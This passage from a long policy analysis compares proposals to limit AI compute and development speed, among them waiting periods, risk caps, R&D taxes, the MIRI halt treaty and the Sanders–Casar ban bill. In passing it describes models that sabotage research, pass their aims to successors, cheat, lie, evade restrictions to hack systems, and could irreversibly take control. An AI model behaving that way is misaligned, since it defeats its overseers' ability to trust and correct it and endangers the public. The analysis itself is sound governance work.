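As an alternative to fixed shares, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government let companies use a model to carry out or assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train and sell new models without delay. The public would then have a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which would give outsiders a chance to find its faults. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass on its own aims to its successor.

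The group's model predicts that progress under the rule would be faster than under fixed shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. While AI contributes little to research, a nine-month-old assistant is almost as useful as a new one. Once AI does most of the research, most of the company's work is done by systems nine months behind the newest. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast therefore have little reason to object to the rule, because on their view it would have little effect.

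Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult. Auditors would have to judge whether a model was being used to help build another model. The group would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. The rule would still require tracking compute. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any such restriction.

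Amodei's waiting period works in the same way but is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day version inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The waits that Amodei proposes for legislation would total 12 to 18 months, and nine-month waits would total four and a half years. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. Anthropic's experiment will therefore probably show more about whether a company can keep to a waiting period than about what the waiting period achieves.

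### A limit on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate danger directly, because speed is only a proxy for it. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's planned work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum. The company would defend its plans with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed.

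The group illustrates the idea with figures it considers highly uncertain. In its example, getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The regime lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three leading companies share that 40% risk, each can run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

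The monthly risk each company can be allowed depends on how long the transition lasts. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is about 42%. If the regime stretched the transition to 30 months, capping the combined risk at 40% would limit each company to about 0.6% a month. The group acknowledges that either figure is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

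A risk limit would reward precautions that a compute limit would not. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims, it should withdraw the model, and doing so would lower its assessed risk. The company could also be allowed further progress if it chose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. It could move quickly when the evidence of safety was good. In the group's model of constant shares, the time gained comes too early, and a well-run risk limit would shift it to the later, more dangerous stages.

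A risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Heim and Koessler objected that compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk estimate addresses danger directly but is hard to make reliably. METR, which tests AI models, has assessed risks inside AI companies with their cooperation, but it gave no numerical estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove because the assessments rest on judgement. The group also fears that monthly limits would neglect research that pays off only in the long run. For these reasons it ranks the risk limit last, although it considers a well-run version the best of the four.

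### Caps and taxes on R&D compute

Calero instead argues that the main restriction should apply to all the R&D compute a company uses in a year. Final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, so a limit on single runs would not restrict most of the experiments that produce better algorithms.

A hard cap limits that yearly total. Below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional unit of compute more expensive, but it applies only above a threshold high enough to spare small developers. A separate cap limits any single training run. A company with an approved safety case for faster progress would receive a higher R&D cap, which gives it a commercial reason to invest in safety. If assessors reject a safety case, or if no competent assessors exist, the ordinary cap still applies, so assessors have a smaller role than in the AI Futures Project's risk limit. Calero does not specify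 the caps or tax rates, and expects the government to adjust them as evidence comes in.

The first reason to use both a cap and a tax is that harms grow with compute in different ways. Some grow gradually, such as the strain on institutions that have too little time to adapt. A tax suits these harms because it discourages the least valuable research and lets companies pay to do the rest. Other harms may appear suddenly once models pass a certain point in capability. A tax set slightly too low would let a company pay to go past that point, whereas a cap set below it would stop the company. Nobody knows where that point is, so Calero wants the cap to limit the rate of growth and give tests a chance to detect dangerous abilities as they emerge.

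With a cap, the government also knows how much compute companies will use, but not what the limit will cost them. A tax fixes the cost per unit and lets companies decide how much to use. As research compute becomes more valuable, companies will be more willing to pay the tax, so it will slow development less. Calero sees some merit in this because it relieves part of the pressure that builds up under a fixed limit.

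A tax works badly when the research with the highest commercial value is also the most dangerous. This is quite likely with self-improvement, since a company that expects a decisive lead from automated research would pay almost any rate. Calero also has doubts about tradable permits like those used for carbon emissions, because a FLOP in a leading company's research programme is riskier than one in a start-up, whereas a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it.

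R&D compute is harder to track than a training run because it is spread over thousands of smaller jobs. A company could label research as inference or divide itself into several legal entities, each with its own cap. Calero would combine related entities and count all compute a company controls whose results benefit its research, including failed runs. As a rough check, a regulator could subtract inference compute from the company's total. Even with honest accounting, caps on individual companies restrain only the leaders, so smaller rivals can catch up, and published research would continue to spread.

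### What a restricted company could still train

The cap on single runs is meant as insurance, and a worked example shows how much depends on it. Take a company with one million H100-equivalents that follows the 70/25 rule. It assigns 700,000 chips to customers and 250,000 to published safety research, and keeps 50,000 for capabilities. At 40% utilisation, these deliver

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

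A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the annual total is roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A single training run that used all of it would be six times the size at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. A company that had given up 95% of its compute could still train one of the largest models known in May 2026.

The company would then have no capabilities compute left for testing new ideas. If final runs kept their usual share of about a tenth, the largest would be nearer 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The allocation rule slows algorithmic research in either case, but it cannot prevent a company from spending a year's allowance on a large final run. A company that had promising methods from before the restriction might find this attractive.

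The result is sensitive to the share that the company keeps:

| Share for capabilities research | H100-equivalents | Total in one year | Time to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, under the 70/25 rule | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 579 days |
| 15%, the cap in Larsen and Dean's estimate | 150,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 193 days |
| 64%, their example without pacing | 640,000 | 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 45 days |

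A run cap of 10^27 FLOP, the figure in Aguirre's plan, would add nothing to the 70/25 rule for this company, because it could not complete a run that large within a year. To act as a backstop, the cap would have to be below 6 × 10^26 FLOP. With a 15% share, the 10^27 cap would start to matter after just over six months.

A percentage limit also allows a company twice as much research compute each time it doubles its fleet. Even 5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could supply about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Calero's yearly cap is an absolute amount and would not rise automatically, but a company could save its allowance and use it quickly, for example by running 600,000 chips for one month instead of 50,000 for twelve. A regulator that checked only annual accounts would not notice the run until after it had finished.

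A cap on single runs blocks both routes to a very large model. It also makes cheating harder, because one enormous training job is harder to disguise as inference than many small experiments. Calero adds that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training models to reason step by step would have achieved little with the small models of 2019. A run cap would therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. The cap would have to count all the compute that goes into a model over its lifetime. Otherwise a company could train up to the limit, stop, and continue training the same model under a new name.

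## Strict limits: training bans, chip consolidation and a halt

Plans to slow AI development cap single training runs mainly to guard against evasion. Supporters of a halt make that cap the main rule, and some would set it well below the size of today's largest models. They expect slower progress only to delay disaster a little, because nobody knows how large a model must be to become dangerous, or how to control it once it is.

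### Why stop training instead of controlling use

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in the most detail and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI. They want to keep every country from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. That could take decades. Developers cannot set a model's aims by hand, and current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In other fields, such as nuclear power, governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less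 likely.

A government that accepted all this could still let companies train powerful models and then control how people use them. The argument against this is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. To finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months, a company needs about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them, which cost about $400,000 in 2025, can hold the model.

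A regulator that waits until someone has stolen or published the model must therefore watch every small cluster in the world. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. Governments would also need to act before a model can do much of the work of AI research. Such a model could find algorithms that need less compute, and each discovery would weaken the limits on hardware.

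The comparison is most convincing for harms that a single copy of an AI model can cause. Thirteen chips can run only a limited number of AI agents at once, but that is enough for someone who wants help with a pathogen. A group that wanted to automate AI research would need many more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

A ban on further training may also come too late. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, companies may already be using the kind of models that the MIRI paper was meant to prevent, and the ban would leave those models running.

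### The MIRI agreement

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first executive council. The coalition would then try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a two-country pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. The agreement divides training runs into three bands:

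- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.

The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. OpenAI's entire estimated chip fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 24 minutes. The authors chose a cautious number because they consider a ban that starts too high much more harmful than one that starts too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. The parties could change the thresholds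 during the negotiations or later.

To enforce the bands, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracing even if new ones soon vastly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

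The limit of 16 makes sense in light of how long such a cluster would need to reach the ban level. At 40% utilisation, it delivers

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would cut this to two and a half years. But the cluster would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so its owner could easily do a run that needed approval without asking for it. Keeping clusters small therefore helps enforce the ban much more than it helps enforce the rules for the monitored band.

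Someone could shorten the five years by secretly linking ten such clusters over the internet. If the clusters worked together without losing efficiency, which is an optimistic assumption, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months with about $5 million worth of chips.

The other is algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the owner of one 16-chip cluster could wait 18 months before starting a training run and finish in roughly two and a half years instead of five, without buying more chips. After the wait, the same capability would take less than a fifth of the compute, so the run would last about 11 months.

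This is why the agreement restricts research as well as hardware. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and according to the paper, monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate cited in the paper is that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method not based on today's neural networks might need much less compute still.

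The research ban would cover work towards superintelligence and work that undermines verification. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to work towards superintelligence, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. For training runs in the middle band, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary.

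People could still legally use existing models on chips in monitored facilities or in small clusters. The agreement explicitly exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The protein model AlphaFold 2 would fall below the ban level, although a developer might need approval to train something similar. The paper acknowledges that the world would lose the benefits of more capable models, that the US would give up its technological lead, and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

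Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments powers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but expect a greater danger without the agreement, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To limit governments' abuse of the new powers, they propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their answer will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is coming has to weigh a definite increase in surveillance against a concentration of power that may never happen.

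The MIRI authors and Amodei also disagree sharply about how long the halt should last. Amodei wants one or two more years for alignment work. The MIRI authors doubt the common hope that AI systems will do most of this work themselves, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would still prepare for a much longer one, since leaders could shorten it if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

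### Higher, lower and movable limits

Other plans for a halt also cap training compute, but the caps differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would permit training runs up to 10^27 FLOP. The largest known models had passed 10^26 by May 2026, so this cap would leave room for less than a tenfold increase.

Aguirre's second cap, on inference, has no counterpart in the other plans. It limits an AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to 100,000 H100s running at their peak. The count includes every computation that could have changed a given output. Chips serving unrelated customers would therefore seem to count separately, while a large group of agents that exchange results would seem to count as one system. The cap is therefore relevant to automated research, which a limit on training alone does not cover.

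Aguirre would begin with an American pause. On national security grounds, the executive branch would tell companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Other countries could carry on, so the US would urge them to take similar steps and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. The warning would give other governments a reason to join, but one determined rival could end the pause by refusing.

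*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily stopping all training runs above a threshold size. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group. The paper leaves regulators to set and revise the threshold, and mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example from existing proposals. It argues that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot serve as the trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of.

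They would use tests to adjust the threshold instead. Suppose a new model matches the previous best one across a broad set of tests but used only a third as much compute. An expert panel could then lower the threshold in proportion, with a margin for error in the tests. This is meant to answer the objection that better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. It works only if regulators learn of the more efficient model in time, and the panel would still have to choose the first threshold without such a comparison.

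To enforce the pause, manufacturers could build a ceiling on total FLOP into chips, or make chips stop working without a valid licence. Registries and identity checks would show who holds the chips. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many exist, whereas the MIRI agreement lets the world keep its chips and add more. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these measures, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready, but think further research and investment could make them feasible. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about controlling chips remotely, since an owner could decline to install an update.

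The fourth plan is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

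The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is well below the current frontier. According to the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS used, around eighteen models had passed it by May 2026. During the pause, a leading company could train a new model only with less than a tenth of the compute used for the largest models. The pause would also affect much smaller companies, because Heim and Koessler's cost estimate implies that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost only about $7 million in 2024.

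Companies could still train models as large as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which the MIRI agreement would forbid. They could also improve their methods with smaller experiments. If compute requirements kept falling by two-thirds each year, after two years a model just below the bill's threshold could match one that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. A short pause would hold back the frontier considerably, but a long one would gradually lose its effect unless Congress or the department lowered the threshold.

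| Plan | What it limits | Level | What stays legal | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training FLOP, unmonitored chips, research | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Existing models, specialised AI, smaller runs (with approval above 10^22 FLOP) | Sanctions on states, then action to disrupt the project |
| Keep the Future Human | Training FLOP, speed of inference | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Systems below both caps, under rules that depend on their abilities | Strict liability; criminal penalties in the worst cases |
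| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training FLOP, possibly chip production | Set and revised by regulators | Runs below the threshold | Fines and seizure of chips, as examples |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training FLOP during the pause; certain capabilities permanently | 10^25 operations; performance above humans in most domains | Smaller systems; later, advanced systems with federal approval | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of charter and assets |

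### What developers could still build

The two American plans, Aguirre's and the bill, both allow advanced AI below or after the ban, and both then regulate it according to what it can do. Aguirre assesses three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, consequential tasks without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do many things for which nobody specifically trained it, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was strong only in generality, and AlphaFold only in intelligence. The duties increase with the number of strong properties:

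| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus security, human control and a permanent off switch |
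| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Today's leading models, which work through long software tasks by themselves, would probably belong in RT-3. Aguirre would let companies build such systems below the caps if they could prove them safe enough. The tiers also resolve much of the objection that 10^27 is too high, because a dangerous model below the cap would still need approval before training. But approval depends on predicting what the model will be able to do, and a developer may learn that only by training it.

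Aguirre's plan also uses liability law to encourage companies to keep their systems small or specialised. Developers and operators of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, and a victim could claim the full amount from any of those responsible. Ordinary fault-based rules would apply to systems that are weak, narrow, unable to act without close human involvement, or demonstrably safe. They would also apply to systems below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10^26 FLOP for training. A company would need only credible compute figures to claim this last exemption.

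The bill has a similar second stage. Once the pause ended, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities. That access is closer to a bank examiner's than to anything in the state reporting laws.

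The permanent ban is harder to apply than the pause because it has no compute threshold. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, also included systems that merely match humans across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill seems to exclude AI that only matches humans, but officials would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to measure human performance in it. A company may also discover that a model exceeds human performance only after training it, when the company already possesses an illegal system, so the department would have to catch such projects in advance when it reviews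 development plans.

The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the ban also covers AI that builds AI.

Critics object that this part of the bill would outlaw existing products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, partly supports this. It warns that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, and can automate research to build smarter AI.

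Casar responds that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. This is plausible for the pause, which targets the development of new advanced models. It is less convincing for the ban on precursor traits, because current models sometimes deceive people. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep its product by changing it. However, no one yet knows whether a model can be reliably trained not to deceive people, which is one of the unsolved problems behind MIRI's proposal for a halt.

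### Penalties and the bill's prospects

The penalties depend on whom each plan has to deter. The MIRI agreement deals mainly with states, so its sanctions begin with diplomacy and economic pressure. If those fail, member states could disrupt a project by other means, as countries have sometimes done to enforce arms-control agreements. Aguirre's plan relies more on fear of lawsuits. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

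The bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years, which its sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could lose its charter, its intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. These penalties could deter a company with billions of dollars at stake far better than New York's maximum fine of $3 million. They also make the bill's vague definition of superintelligence a more serious problem, because an engineer could face prison over a disputed test result.

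Some in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, since China could continue. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That supports binding rules but does not address China. Sanders addressed China more directly in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, with a comparison to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would instruct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. But the American pause would begin at once and, unlike Aguirre's plan, would not depend on how other countries responded.

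Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting the danger but called for "a more measured approach".

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions of the proposal, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are both still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has since called for a pause and a permanent ban. If the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They would then have a friendlier majority, but the president opposes broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill.

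## The case against mandatory limits on compute

Opponents of mandatory limits make several arguments, few of which depend on AI being safe. They argue that limits would delay benefits, block harmless work, protect the largest companies and give the state a power it might abuse. They also argue that voluntary cooperation would give the government the information it needs at a lower cost. Many add that compute is a poor measure of risk and that China would overtake a country that imposed limits. The most powerful opponent, the Trump administration, has put its alternative in writing.

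### The US administration's position

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order has no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask for a decision while developing a model. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

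All of this is voluntary. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Another clause preserves any authority agencies have under existing laws, so the order does not ban licensing outright.

Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order in May. He did not want to risk endangering the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Before that version was drafted, some officials had publicly compared the planned framework to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Both the earlier version and the signed order ruled out that approach.

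When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes more of the post, in which he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He was therefore defending wide presidential discretion rather than making the usual case for small government.

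On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new official term for AI. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the Accord's four "layers of controls and audits". The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December, when SpaceX was listed in place of xAI. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

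| Layer | What each company promises | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use; prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
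| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January |

None of the four layers limits compute or the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord's own text says it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

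### Delayed benefits and harmless uses

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If he is right, a year's delay would mean a year of lost economic growth and new medical treatments arriving a year later, too late for some patients. IFP shares this concern, even though it wants the government to prepare for a slowdown. A cap on training also stops large models whatever their purpose, while the June order at least targets a specific dangerous ability and leaves other models alone.

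Supporters of limits reply that people would keep the models they already have, and that a delay is temporary while a catastrophe may not be. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of it. A one-year delay would lose one-fiftieth as much, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The two sides would have to disagree about whether it does. This threshold would be lower if the calculation also counted the lives lost in the catastrophe, and higher if it gave less weight to distant benefits.

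On these assumptions, someone who puts the whole risk below 2% could not justify the delay. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, regulation lowers the chance that AI takes control from 75% to about 40%, and that 35-point reduction would justify a delay of up to 17 years. The argument from lost benefits therefore depends on estimates of how large the danger is and how much of it a limit would remove. Opponents can accept that the danger is considerable and still doubt that companies would use the extra time well.

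The order's more selective approach also has a drawback, because testers can examine a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it. The order's 30-day access period comes before release, but the OpenAI models that attacked outside organisations in July were unreleased. OpenAI could have consulted the government about them during development, but the order would not have required it to.

### Protection for large companies

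A cap on new training runs can preserve the lead of whoever trained first. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a leading company could apparently keep selling a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP during the pause, while a new competitor would have to stay below 10^25. A start-up with no customers would need an exemption from the AI Futures Project's compute shares, because it could not devote 70% of its chips to serving customers. Audits and safety cases also cost a small company a larger part of its revenue.

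These effects make some opponents suspicious of executives who ask for limits. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suggested a commercial motive, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability claims, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A selfish motive would be a good reason not to let the leading companies write the limits themselves, but it would not make the limits ineffective.

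The best reply is that thresholds can be set high enough to exempt small developers, though this works much better for moderate limits than for the strictest ones. A university or start-up running 256 H100s at 40% utilisation gets about 10^17 FLOP/s. It would need three years to reach 10^25 FLOP and 31 years to reach 10^26, so a limit at either level would hardly affect it. But it would reach the MIRI agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP in less than four months, and it would have 16 times as many chips as that agreement allows outside monitored facilities.

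AI compute has also become more concentrated without any cap, as the five largest American owners have increased their share. Calero points out that limits that apply only to the leaders could even help smaller rivals catch up.

Voluntary schemes can favour large companies too. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models before release. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. New companies can at least plan around a threshold published in a statute.

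### Chinese objections to Amodei's plan

Critics in China accuse the US as a whole of seeking a monopoly. Amodei's plan would keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on the copying of American models through distillation, and protect model weights from theft. These measures are meant to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. The state-run newspaper Global Times called this approach a "Cold War playbook" that relies on "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Its *Targeting China's AI* also argues that cutting Chinese companies out of the global industry would make a loss of control more likely.

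Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) saw little difference between Amodei and the American politicians who oppose a moratorium because, in their view, both want to keep China behind.

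China objects mainly to unequal terms. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance, and Chinese officials have also warned about AI risks. A treaty could address China's objection by setting the same limit for both countries, as the MIRI agreement would, but the US would then give up the lead that Amodei's plan tries to protect.

### Government power and private computing

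A government that rations compute can decide who may build one of the most valuable technologies in the economy. Opponents can point to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon barred government use of the company's products. When the administration blocked foreign users of Mythos and Fable in June, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, according to RedState. In September, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and that the company now behaved like a "perfect little angel".

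Some of these measures may have had good security reasons, but a company that needed official permission for its next training run would have a strong incentive not to criticise the officials who grant it.

However, the administration did all this without a compute law. The AI Futures Project argues that uniform compute rules are harder to turn against one company than case-by-case judgements of risk. Every company gets the same limit, and an auditor can count chips and hours. A company falsely accused of exceeding the limit could use its records to disprove the accusation.

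This protection is incomplete. Officials could choose a uniform number that hurts one company most. Requiring at least 70% of compute to go to customers, for instance, would barely constrain a company that already sells most of its compute but would severely constrain one that specialises in research. Exemptions, such as Calero's higher cap for companies with an approved safety case, reward careful developers, but they also bring back official discretion, and a hostile government could withhold them.

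Limits also raise a concern about private computing, because a government can enforce them only if it knows who holds large numbers of chips and roughly what the chips are doing. A registry or an identity check introduced for a few AI companies could later cover university laboratories and ordinary cloud customers, and officials could use the records for other purposes.

Careful design can reduce the intrusion, for example by having cloud providers report only chip-hours. Few customers rent enough chips to approach 10^26 FLOP. But a high limit may not stay high. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, and a regulator lowers a 10^25 FLOP cap to match. After five years the cap would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which the laboratory with 256 chips could reach in less than five days. The regulator would then have to monitor thousands of organisations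 that it could previously ignore. The MIRI agreement's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they limit what scientists may study.

### What voluntary cooperation provides

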